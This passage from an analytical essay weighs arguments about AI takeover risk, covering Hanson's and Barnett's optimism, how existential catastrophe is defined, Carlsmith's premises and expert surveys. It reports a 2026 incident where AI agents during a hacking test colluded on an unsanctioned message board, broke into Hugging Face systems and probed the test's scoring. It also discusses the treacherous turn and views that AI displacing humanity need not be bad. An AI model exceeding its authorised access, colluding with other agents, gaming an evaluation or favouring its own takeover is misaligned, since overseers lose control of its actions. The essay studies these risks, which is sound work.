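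Shapira objected that the conditions aren't independent. If a system has become vastly more capable than people and no longer shares their values, monitoring is much more likely to have failed too. For example, if the first condition has a 50% chance, and each of the others has an 80% chance given those before it, the probability of all seven is 0.5 × 0.8⁶, or about 13%. Hanson replied that someone who thinks the conditions go together has to describe the underlying event that would cause them all. Shapira thinks he can, because he expects a single machine to far surpass human intelligence soon after reaching it. Hanson doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that could increase like that. He thinks humans got ahead of other animals mainly through culture, the ability to copy and accumulate what others have learned.

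They were therefore arguing about a sudden takeover by one system, and Hanson pressed Shapira to justify a 50% chance of everyone dying within a generation. A year earlier, Hanson had put the chance of a fast AI takeoff ending the world at less than 1%, according to Richard Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*. But Hanania adds that Hanson also expects artificial life to conquer the Earth eventually, and thinks the planet's rulers are unlikely to resemble us much.

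In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, an essay on his blog, Hanson writes that AI systems might become more capable and eventually displace biological humans, "either peacefully or via violent revolutions". He asks why we should worry more about this than about our biological descendants doing the same, since they too would probably differ greatly from us, grow richer and take over positions of power, and might even revolt.

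If displacement by AI counted as doom, Hanson's probability of doom would depend mostly on the time frame. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. In the debate with Shapira, he said it was "not at all crazy" to think that people might still do some jobs better than AI in 2100. His probability of displacement by 2100 might therefore be modest, but with no end date it would be high, perhaps close to 1.

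Hanson also has reasons for calm about a slower loss of control. He told AI Impacts about an exchange with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had described AI systems gradually getting out of hand. Hanson took this to be an agency problem, in which someone hired to act for you pursues their own ends, and replied that economists haven't found such problems to be worse when the person hired is smarter. By Hanson's account, Christiano said he meant something else, that wealth would move to the AI systems. Hanson answered that any large social change can move wealth around, and he didn't see why this one would move more of it or move it more suddenly. But someone who thinks AI-owned wealth is as good as human-owned wealth has little reason to investigate further, so it is hard to tell how much of Hanson's calm comes from his forecast.

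In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith reads Hanson as denying two claims made by people who worry about AI. The first is that AI systems are more likely than future humans to kill everyone, overthrow governments or violate property rights. The second is that AI systems are more likely to have values that would make the future nearly worthless. On this reading, Hanson concludes that the extra fear of AI is an arbitrary preference for one's own group. Denying the first claim would lower p and, where killing is concerned, H. Denying the second would raise r.

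Hanson's r is high mostly because he expects a human-run future to be worth less by today's standards, whereas many people who think a takeover would be fine argue that AI systems would do well with the future. He expects human values to change greatly even without AI, because he thinks no fixed human core limits them and reason has had only a modest influence on how they have changed. Suppose that, by the standards of people alive today, a human-run future would be worth 30 out of 100 after a thousand years of such change, and an AI-run future would be worth 25. Then r is 25/30, or about 0.83. Someone who assumed that humans would keep today's values would compare the same AI-run future with 100 and get an r of 0.25. Hanson made a similar point to AI Impacts in 2019, saying that AI didn't seem much worse than other future scenarios in how much value it was likely to destroy. Part of this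 disagreement is about how much humans will change, which has little to do with AI.

One commenter on Hanson's essay thought he had missed the main worry, which is that AI systems may have no values at all. The commenter asked whether a future of automated factories building self-driving cars, with no people in it, would be good. Hanson mentions the fear that AI would have no feelings, but as one of several opinions that go with partiality towards humans. He takes this correlation as evidence that partiality drives the opinions, although he accepts that the opinions can also cause partiality. Someone who first became convinced that AI systems have no feelings would have a good reason to be partial towards humans.

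Hanson keeps his argument about likelihood separate from his argument about badness. He writes that even if he felt much more partial to humans, he would still think it too early for strong regulation, because an apocalypse soon would take too many unlikely events. A reader can accept this argument without sharing his view of AI successors. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he also argues first that AI systems are far from being able or inclined to kill everyone, and then calls them our descendants. Readers still interpret him differently. One wrote to him, after hours of reading and listening, that they couldn't tell whether he thought an actually bad outcome was impossible or just very unlikely. Another replied to the essay that Hanson didn't deny that AI would end biological humanity, and simply didn't mind.

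### Barnett's peaceful takeover

Barnett expects AI systems to gain power without seizing it. He doubts the "treacherous turn", in which a misaligned AI pretends to be friendly while weak, then takes over the world by surprise once strong. He thinks it more likely that no single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments. Misaligned systems would instead campaign for legal rights, get jobs, trade their labour for property, and pursue their goals within existing institutions. He compares them to genetically engineered people, who might become much cleverer than everyone else without trying to overthrow the state.

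This lowers the probability of a violent takeover. But AI systems could still earn and buy most of the world's decisive power. If that happened without humanity having thought the question through, it would also be an AI takeover. Barnett's probability, like Hanson's, would therefore rise if peaceful displacement counted. His might rise sooner, since he doesn't share Hanson's expectation that AI will need a century or more.

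Barnett argues that such AI systems would probably benefit people, because both sides gain from specialising and trading. He is right about the gains, but they don't guarantee anyone a living. If an AI system can do an hour of someone's work for 50 cents, an employer has no reason to pay that person much more than that, and the trade would still count as a gain for both sides. People who owned land or shares could do very well, while people with only their labour to sell might not be able to afford food. In his commentary after the debate, Shapira made the related point that horses stopped sharing in economic growth once people no longer needed them for transport.

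A peaceful takeover also depends on AI systems continuing to respect human property and law after they no longer have to. In the debate, Shapira said the rule of law had failed his grandfather's family, who were Jews in Poland. Hanson accepted that laws can change suddenly. He proposed that people and AI systems share the same courts, markets and governments, so that AI systems would be tied to us and less likely to turn on us. Shapira later wrote that a much stronger group can decide whether to keep a weaker one in its legal system.

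The peaceful route in Barnett's forecast depends on governments granting AI systems legal rights, but he also expects governments to over-regulate AI, as he thinks they do most technologies. Such governments seem unlikely to let AI systems own property. If they refused, a misaligned system would have fewer lawful ways to get what it wanted, and force might look more attractive.

Barnett also thinks that alignment, getting AI systems to have the goals their makers intend, will probably be fairly easy. He spent dozens of hours testing GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, and judged it more law-abiding and ethical than a large fraction of people, even on thought experiments that were almost certainly not in its training data. He argues that judging an action is usually easier than coming up with one, so people could train a system slightly more capable than themselves, use it to help train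 the next, and so on. One commenter replied that researchers had tried such a chain, with weaker models supervising stronger ones. It helped on chess puzzles but not on predicting which answers people would prefer, the task closest to training a chatbot.

Barnett combines these forecasts with a view that lowers D. He thinks that AI systems will probably be conscious and will have learned many human moral ideas, and he would be happy for misaligned ones to have some control of the future. He also doubts that aligning AI with human preferences has much moral value in itself. But he does not think that every takeover would be fine. He writes that he probably wouldn't raise the probability of human extinction by 40 percentage points to cure ageing. Since he also cares particularly about people alive today, a takeover that killed them would be a serious harm by his own standards. He denies that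 the takeover he expects would be bad, and relies on his forecast to rule out the worst ones.

### Evidence from the incidents of 2026

The seven positions are open to different kinds of evidence.

| Optimist | Main reason for calm | Evidence that should cause more concern |
|---|---|---|
| Belrose and Pope | Developers can control AI through training | AI systems pursuing aims that training should have removed |
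| Narayanan and Kapoor | Institutions will limit AI's power | AI systems gaining access that nobody gave them |
| LeCun | Current AI won't reach human level; later AI can have built-in guardrails | Dangerous behaviour below human level, or guardrails that fail |
| Sutton | Consciousness can continue without humans | Signs that AI systems aren't conscious |
| Faggella | A worthy successor would be better than humanity | Signs that the likely successor would be unworthy |
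| Hanson | A sudden takeover needs many unlikely events; successors will be our descendants | AI systems improving suddenly or acting together; signs that they will inherit little from us |
| Barnett | AI systems will work within the law and matter morally | AI systems preferring theft to trade; signs that they aren't conscious |

In July 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' messages and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). It reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR judged that they seemed mainly to be trying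 to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

This incident counts against the reassuring forecasts to different degrees. AI agents did something their developers hadn't authorised, which Belrose and Pope's argument would lead us to expect less. But the aim METR describes looks more like a side effect of training systems to do well on tests than a secret plan for power, and investigators could read the agents' messages, the kind of access that Belrose and Pope say makes AI easier to control than people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI systems to earn access by proving themselves reliable, and these agents took it without doing so. But the company found out, responded and let outsiders investigate, much as firms do after accidents with other technologies. The incident doesn't contradict LeCun's claim about human-level intelligence, but it suggests that AI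 systems can cause this kind of trouble without reaching that level.

Hanson may have the most to explain. One of his seven conditions was that no other AI system would notice and oppose a rogue one, and he told Shapira that billions of AI systems at similar levels would be rivals who kept each other in check. In this case, more than half the agents joined in. He could fairly reply that they were hardly rivals, since they came from one company and were taking the same test. But then the safeguard depends on AI systems having different makers and different interests, which many copies of a single model may lack.

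How much a single incident should change someone's estimate of p depends on how much more likely the incident would be in a world heading for a takeover than in one that isn't. Suppose an optimist starts with p at 1% and thinks the incident is three times as likely if a takeover is coming. The odds rise from 1:99 to 3:99, so p rises to about 3% and expected harm roughly triples. For someone who thinks the loss would be zero, expected harm stays at zero.

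The incident is almost no evidence of what a takeover would be like. The agents wanted to know how a test was scored, which doesn't show whether they have experiences or how systems like them would treat people if they ran the world. Their interest in the score is also little reason to think they would make poor successors, because what a system pursues in a test is weak evidence about what it would do with a civilisation, just as a student's interest in the marking scheme reveals little about how they would run a country. So Sutton could accept every finding in METR's investigation, agree that people are losing control of AI faster than he thought, and be no more worried than before.

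## Do definitions of existential risk already assume that takeover is bad?

Sutton expects AI to succeed humanity and isn't troubled by the prospect. Whether he should agree that AI poses an "existential risk" depends on what the phrase means. Some writers use it for a particular event, such as the death of every human being. Others use it for a great loss of value, whatever the cause. An estimate of the probability of such a loss combines judgements about p and D, so it may be low because the person thinks takeover is unlikely or because, given their values, takeover would not be a great loss.

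### "Earth-originating intelligent life"

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This wording doesn't require the intelligent life to be human. Bostrom later explained that he saw no reason to think the biological idea of a species matches what we have reason to value. If people evolved or altered themselves until they were no longer *Homo sapiens*, that need not be a catastrophe.

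A flourishing AI civilisation would also come from Earth and be intelligent. If it counts as "life", humanity's replacement by it would not be an existential catastrophe on this definition, even if the AI systems killed eight billion people in the process. H would be enormous, but the definition only concerns the long-term future. So an event that nearly everyone would call a catastrophe may not count as an existential catastrophe.

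Bostrom's examples are harder to fit to his wording. He lists "badly programmed superintelligence" among what he calls bangs, disasters in which Earth-originating intelligent life suddenly goes extinct. In his example, people ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing them. But the machine is intelligent, comes from Earth and survives, so the example is a bang only if the machine doesn't count as intelligent life.

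In a 2012 version, Bostrom wrote of the destruction of this life's potential for "desirable future development". With that wording it no longer matters whether the calculator-builder is alive, since hardly anyone would call a solar system full of arithmetic desirable. But someone now has to judge which AI-run futures are desirable, and successionists and their critics disagree about that. Bostrom's category of whimpers, in which a posthuman civilisation develops until the things we value have all but disappeared, also depends on a judgement about what is valuable. If understanding and consciousness continued in machines, Sutton might conclude that nothing essential had been lost, while a person who valued the human species for its own sake would consider the same outcome a whimper.

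Bostrom acknowledged one such judgement in 2002. He wrote that if it really were better not to exist, we shouldn't count humanity's collective suicide as an existential disaster, and that his definition of bangs implicitly assumes it is not better.

### Who counts as humanity?

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a forum post written for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes him explaining that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to, so his definition is less partial to humans than it sounds next to Bostrom's. He focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons and can examine the world and decide to do what is best.

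For Ord, whether a flourishing AI civilisation would be a catastrophe therefore depends on whether its members respond to moral reasons, which isn't the same as having experiences. AI systems that felt nothing but acted on good moral arguments would seem to count as part of humanity, while blissfully happy systems that couldn't respond to moral arguments would not. If the happy systems replaced us, Ord's definition, read literally, could make this an existential catastrophe. The forum post accepts a similar oddity, that an existential catastrophe might in theory not be bad at all, for example because unrelated aliens would make good use of the part of the universe we left empty.

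"Potential" also needs interpreting. In a footnote to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith points out that Ord deliberately doesn't specify how to measure it. One option is to measure humanity's potential by the value of the best future still open to it. But very good futures would be open to an AI regime that could choose them, even if it almost certainly won't, just as jumping out of a window is open to Carlsmith although he has no intention of doing it. So if the AI rulers counted as part of humanity, a takeover by systems that were going to waste the universe would leave humanity's potential intact. Measuring potential by the expected value of the future avoids this, but then learning that the universe is much smaller than we thought would count as an existential catastrophe.

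Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, argues that there is no clear agreement on what "humanity" means, and that whether we ought to prevent human extinction often depends on what we value about humans. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, applies theories of what we are. If each of us is a living organism of the species *Homo sapiens*, no AI system can be one of us, and we are extinct in a world with only AI systems in it. If we are minds that happen to run on brains, some AI systems might be similar enough to count as "us". Sauchelli thinks writers on existential risk need an idea of "us" that is broad enough to include our evolved descendants and narrow enough to leave out dangerous AI. Without one, they can decide whether a takeover counts as our extinction by choosing how to use the word "us".

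### A large fraction of the future's value

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves rejects defining an existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species, partly because replacement by another dominant species, including AI, need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Her condition is that the successor has the properties that made humans special, which she takes to be intelligence and sentience (the capacity for experiences that go well or badly). She relaxes this condition in a footnote, saying that AI systems without feelings could replace us without catastrophe if they went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives.

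She ends up close to defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She measures that value by how much would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly, and suggests that "a large fraction" could reasonably mean 90% or 50%.

Since a takeover destroys a fraction 1 − r of F, and F is usually far larger than H for people who reason this way, a takeover is an existential catastrophe if

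1 − r > α,

where α is the chosen threshold. An AI-run future worth 20% of the human one is a catastrophe if α is 50%, but not if α is 90%. An AI-run future worth 60% of the human one is never a catastrophe on either threshold, although it might be a terrible loss. With 10¹⁷ future lives at stake, the figure in Thornley's charity example, it would cost the equivalent of 4 × 10¹⁶ of them. This is a good reason to be wary of the label. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* makes a related complaint, that the field's vocabulary has locked in old rules of thumb and draws people away from calculating expected value.

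Greaves also has to say what it means for an event to "bring about" a loss. She imagines a dictatorship that AI technology has secretly made permanent. If people later find out that it is permanent, their expectations collapse, but the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over, not when people found out. To get this result, she prefers to ask what would follow if an event happened and everything up to that point stayed as it was (counterfactual imaging), rather than what we should expect after learning that the event has happened (conditioning).

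The choice can change whether a takeover counts as a catastrophe. The optimist from earlier is 90% sure that AI systems will be decent, and puts the chance of a takeover at 1% if they are and 50% if they aren't. Suppose that decent AI rulers would make the future as good as a human one and others would make it worthless. Before anyone knows whether a takeover will happen, the future is worth 0.95F in expectation, because there is a 5% chance of a takeover by systems that aren't decent. Learning that a takeover will happen would cut this to about 0.15F, since most takeovers involve systems that aren't decent. That is a loss of 84%, a catastrophe if α is 50%. With imaging, the optimist imagines a takeover in each possible world without changing what the AI systems are like there. They are decent in 90% of worlds, so the future is worth 0.9F, a loss of about 5%.

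Both methods are valid, but calculating expected harm requires the figure from conditioning. An optimist who multiplied p by a small D from imaging would again be reusing the original 90% in the second half of the argument. It is safer to describe the event more narrowly, as a takeover by systems that aren't decent, because that is a catastrophe under either method.

### Definitions that name an event

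Other writers avoid most of these difficulties by naming what happens to people. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, released a statement saying that it is important to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the statement alongside separate work on gradual disempowerment. A statement about extinction is easy to understand, and a person can sign it without deciding what an AI civilisation would be worth. But it also leaves open whether losing control while staying alive would matter, so someone who thought a bloodless takeover harmless could sign it in good faith.

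Sienicki and Sienicki (October 2026) treat the extinction of *Homo sapiens*, permanent disempowerment and irreversible civilisational collapse as separate endpoints that can overlap. In a collapse, people may survive but have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable human civilisation. Handing decisions to machines is not enough to count as disempowerment, since people may still be able to replace the systems or reverse the arrangement.

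Someone can forecast extinction or disempowerment in this sense without deciding whether AI systems matter morally. A flourishing AI civilisation without humans would count as extinction, however good it was. Strictly, the gradual evolution of people into a new species would count too, which is why Greaves abandoned a definition based on the species. Extinction and disempowerment are defined without value words, but Sienicki and Sienicki group all three endpoints under "existential catastrophe", a name that implies they are bad.

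*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) uses "existential risk" to mean the risk that humanity does not survive. According to Sauchelli, it counts extinction, near-extinction and loss of autonomy as ways of not surviving. This is a more demanding idea of survival than the ordinary one, since people who lived long and comfortable lives under AI rule might not count as having survived.

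The table compares two imaginary takeovers. In one, AI systems kill everyone and then build a flourishing civilisation. In the other, people live on comfortably but permanently lose control, and the AI systems do nothing worthwhile with the future.

| Whose definition | Everyone dies; AI civilisation flourishes | People are comfortable; AI-run future is worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Not an existential catastrophe, if AI systems count as intelligent life | Existential catastrophe |
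| Ord | Not one, if the AI systems are moral agents | Existential catastrophe on most readings |
| Greaves | Not one, if enough lives go well | Existential catastrophe |
| Center for AI Safety statement | Covered, as extinction | Not covered |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | Covered, as extinction | Covered, as disempowerment |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Covered, as extinction | Covered, as loss of autonomy |

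Bostrom, Ord and Greaves assume that an existential catastrophe is bad, but they leave open whether an AI takeover would be one. People assume that takeover is bad when they list it among existential catastrophes without arguing that it belongs there.

### Carlsmith's sixth premise

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made public in April 2021, is still a useful model because it gives the missing argument its own premise. Carlsmith considers AI systems that are better than the best humans at some powerful skill, such as research or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how gaining power would help them. He asks what would have to happen by 2070 for such systems to cause an existential catastrophe, and gives each step a probability, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

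| Premise | Probability | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
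| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's first five premises are forecasts, and together they imply a 5.4% chance of this kind of takeover. The sixth is a version of the claim that takeover would be bad, and he rounds the result of all six to about 5%. He admits that he hadn't thought about the sixth premise very much, and he discusses only briefly why someone might doubt it. One reason would be a belief that all sufficiently intelligent systems come to want the same, objectively right things. He is unconvinced, because a system programmed to lose at chess would not start trying to win or to spread joy as it grew more intelligent. He also mentions that the AI systems might be conscious, or have goals that partly match ours.

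A reader might accept all of Carlsmith's forecasts but think AI systems would probably make good use of the future, and so set the sixth premise at 30%. The total becomes 0.054 × 0.30, or about 1.6%. The estimated risk falls by two thirds, although the reader considers takeover exactly as likely as Carlsmith did.

A second reader could reach the same 1.6% by leaving the sixth premise at 95% and lowering the third from 40% to about 13%, because they think safe systems are easier to build. This reader puts the chance of disempowerment at 1.7%. If both readers report "a 1.6% risk from AI", nobody can tell that the first thinks humanity is three times as likely to lose control as the second does.

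In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. A change to the sixth premise can't explain the increase, because even at 100% it would only have brought his original total to 5.4%. He must have become more worried about the forecasts in the first five premises, or about routes to catastrophe outside all six. He had said from the start that such routes existed, so the product was a lower bound. If his new figure were exactly 10%, with the sixth premise still at 95%, the chance of disempowerment would be about 10.5%. The reader who puts that premise at 30% would get about 3.2%, still less than Carlsmith's first estimate.

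The sixth premise covers takeovers in which misaligned systems have already done over a trillion dollars of damage and people have failed to stop them, which is a poor sign of how those systems would treat anyone. It leaves out any handover that people choose with full knowledge, and Carlsmith thinks such a handover may ultimately be right. If a reader chooses 30% for this premise, the remaining 70% can still include takeovers that kill a great many people but fall short of an existential catastrophe.

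### Estimating survival instead

Cappelen and colleagues' argument has no counterpart to the sixth premise. They estimate the danger by describing four ways humanity might survive, which they call "survival stories". Technical obstacles could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people could ban the research that would make it so. If it became extremely powerful anyway, its goals could be compatible with ours, or people could reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each had a 50% chance of failing, given that the ones before it had failed, the probability of destruction would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

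The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that there may be other ways to survive, such as well-behaved AI systems holding the others in check, which would make this method's estimate too high. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a possible fifth story and agree that their method gives an upper bound, but they doubt the overestimate is large. They compare the method to predicting whether a friend will miss a party by listing the obvious reasons, where you might overlook a reason but probably not a common one.

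A successionist, who would welcome AI rule, has no reason to lower any factor in this calculation. They could accept the 6% in full and deny that the outcome was bad. That makes the estimate easier to interpret than Carlsmith's total, but less informative about how much is at stake. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh pointed out that humanity might survive at a permanently low level of welfare. Cappelen and colleagues concede that their definition excludes this possibility, and reply that people can define "existential risk" differently for different purposes. They also doubt that such a future is likely, because AI systems competing with us for resources would have little reason to stop at reducing people to subsistence.

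Cappelen and colleagues' comparison of one powerful AI system with many shows how much the definition of existential risk matters. Suppose each system has a 20% chance of being aligned with human interests. With a single system, humanity has a 20% chance of surviving and keeping all the resources. With many systems that bargain peacefully, about 20% are aligned, so humanity survives and keeps about 20% of the resources. They note that a risk-averse person would prefer the second case, but warn that the systems might fight instead, or that the misaligned ones might find it easy to destroy us.

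If the misaligned systems would do nothing of value with their share, each arrangement is worth 20% of F on average. Judged by humanity's chance of survival, many systems are far better, because survival is certain with many and 20% likely with one. Judged by the chance of existential catastrophe, with Greaves's threshold at 50%, many systems are worse, because losing 80% of the future's value is certain with many and 80% likely with one. With the threshold at 90%, many systems are better again, because losing 80% no longer counts as an existential catastrophe. If the misaligned systems would instead use their share as well as people would, none of these cases is an existential catastrophe, even when humanity dies out.

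## Do surveys and forecasts measure how likely takeover is, or how bad?

Anyone who writes a survey question about AI risk has to define the outcome, and most respondents will never have considered whether an AI civilisation counts as part of humanity. They fill gaps in the wording with their own assumptions, so the exact wording determines how far a published figure mixes p with D.

### The two questions AI Impacts asks

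AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It writes to people who have published at leading AI conferences and asks them two kinds of question about terrible outcomes.

The older question is about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents assume such machines will exist and divide 100% probability among five descriptions of their long-run effect on humanity, from extremely good to "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports that the median answers in 2016 were 20% for extremely good and 5% for extremely bad.

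To answer the survey question, a researcher has to forecast what will happen and then rate how good or bad it would be. The only example given of an extremely bad outcome is extinction, so a researcher who expects people to live comfortably under AI rule has no guidance on how to rate that. One might call it extremely bad, while another with the same forecast calls it neutral or even good. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, an older expert poll, has a similar problem. Its respondents gave a 31% probability that the arrival of superintelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity, but "bad" could mean anything from lasting unemployment to a world dictatorship.

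AI Impacts added its other question in 2022, asking for the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024), which reports the 2023 survey, explains that AI Impacts wanted to know how much of the probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes came from extinction or something equally severe, and how much from lesser harms they might have had in mind.

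This question has three versions, described in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, and each respondent gets one at random. The general version gives the cause as "future AI advances", while the control version gives it as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third version adds a 100-year deadline to the general one.

All three come closer to a plain forecast, but "severe" could describe how much power people lose or how bad losing it is for them. "Similarly" adds to the ambiguity because it suggests a comparison with extinction. Someone who expects people to lose all control and live happily afterwards should include that outcome in their estimate if "severe" refers to lost power, but not if it means "as bad as everyone dying".

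### What the gap between them can show

AI Impacts collected answers for its latest survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. On the general version of the question, the mean was 18.3% and the median 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, gives a matching mean and median. In 2023, the same version had a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Across all three versions in the latest survey, the 1,489 answers had a mean of 18.2%, and 26% of these respondents put the probability at 25% or more.

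About 10% of the people AI Impacts contacted replied, and its researchers think staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. The answers also predate the Hugging Face attack and the other incidents of 2026.

Both news reports focus on extinction and disempowerment and give no 2024 figure for the "extremely bad" question, which had a median of 5% in each of the three earlier surveys. The best comparison between the two questions is therefore from 2023, when 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Between 41.2% and 51.4%, depending on the version of the question, gave at least that chance to extinction or severe disempowerment.

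This result is strange if everyone thinks that extinction and severe disempowerment are extremely bad. The category of extremely bad outcomes would then include both of these and others, such as a permanent human tyranny, so it should get the higher probability. One explanation is that some researchers expect AI to take power from people and don't think this would be so terrible. Those researchers would be denying that takeover is bad, and the gap would be a rough sign of how many there are.

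But the control version shows that wording alone can produce a gap this large. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the control version should never get a higher probability than the general one. In 2023 its median was 10%, against 5% for the general version. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the two groups probably had similar opinions. Respondents probably found the outcome easier to picture when the question named a cause, just as some people think a flood caused by an earthquake is more likely than a flood from any cause.

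The two questions differ in other ways too. Respondents to the "extremely bad" question divide 100% among five outcomes and may leave little for the last one, whereas the question about extinction and disempowerment stands alone. The "extremely bad" question is also conditional on high-level machine intelligence existing, and the other isn't.

Equal median probabilities for "extremely bad" outcomes and for extinction or disempowerment wouldn't prove that researchers agree on values. Those who worry about tyranny or mass suffering would give a higher probability to "extremely bad" than to extinction or disempowerment, and those who are relaxed about AI rule would give a lower one, so the differences could cancel out. Since nearly everyone answered both kinds of question, it would be more useful to find individuals who gave disempowerment a much higher probability than an extremely bad outcome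 and ask them why.

### From the question to the headline

AI Impacts says its results don't show how much probability researchers put on literal extinction. It chose the wider wording to include cases that would effectively be the end of humanity. It suspects the share for literal extinction is low, partly because some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments. It also warns that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can mislead, since extinction may bring different causes to mind than disempowerment does.

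It is easy to shorten the survey question's wording when labeling the results. Grace and colleagues put theirs under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?", which leaves out disempowerment. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) goes further by using "existential risk" in its title. It put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, and it notes that their answers probably echo their training data, including published polls. Its summary describes the outcome as extinction or "a similarly permanent disempowerment", omitting the word "severe" from the original question. A comfortable but permanent loss of control therefore fits the summary better than it fits the question.

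The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and other experts about "the end of humanity" by 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper's definition also included a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a Swedish university, gave probabilities between 60% and 80%. A reader who saw only the phrase "the end of humanity" would think they were predicting that everyone will probably die, but their answers might mostly reflect a loss of control.

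Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how AI Impacts framed its question about extinction and disempowerment. AI Impacts replies that its invitations don't mention risk, and that in 2023 respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This is a good answer to the charge that alarmed researchers skewed the sample, but it doesn't show how respondents understood "severe".

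The latest AI Impacts survey also asked how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. Portfolio reports that 83% of researchers thought AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Concern probably tracks expected harm more closely than it tracks either how likely a scenario is or how bad it would be, so it is the hardest of these answers to interpret.

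### Counting deaths instead

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve forecasting, has tried to avoid words like "bad" by counting people. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists on particular dangers debated with superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. FRI treated humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left alive. On an ordinary reading of "people", AI successors don't count, even if they are doing well.

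Counting deaths leaves out takeovers that don't kill many people. In late spring 2026, FRI asked its panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article. That would include a billion deaths from a pathogen that terrorists made with an obedient AI system, even though that isn't a takeover.

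*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports that they put a 21.5% probability on AI acquiring dangerous capabilities and causing mass casualties or losses above $100 billion by 2030. One very expensive computer failure could meet that standard, but a takeover that made everyone richer would not.

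FRI's 2024 study *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend weeks discussing the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. By the end, the median estimate was 20% among the worried participants and 0.12% among the sceptics. FRI defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

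Respondents need almost no value judgments to apply that definition, but it is very narrow. If AI systems ran an enormous economy for their own purposes and kept two million people in comfort on a few islands, the economy and the population would both be above FRI's thresholds, so this would not count as an existential catastrophe. A sceptic could have given 0.12% while expecting an outcome like this.

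The sceptics were much less relaxed about the longer term. When FRI asked about the next thousand years and included other very bad outcomes, such as large falls in population or well-being, the median sceptic's probability was about 30%, against about 40% for the worried group. The worried group's probability was therefore about a third higher than the sceptics', compared with more than 160 times as high on the previous question. FRI changed the deadline and the list of outcomes together, so it's unclear how much each change contributed. But the results suggest that much of the sceptics' calm was limited to this century, as Hanson's may be.

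FRI's work also raises doubt about how well such numbers measure p. According to AI Impacts, Ezra Karger and colleagues, who ran the tournament, gave some people examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then asked them for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". These answers were lower than the ordinary ones by a factor of almost a million. Grace is not persuaded that ordinary answers are that badly inflated, because the effect has appeared only once, to her knowledge, and a researcher whose true estimate was one in a million would be more likely to type 0% or 1% than 5%. She is probably right, but her own results showed that naming a cause can double the median.

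### When the small print settles it

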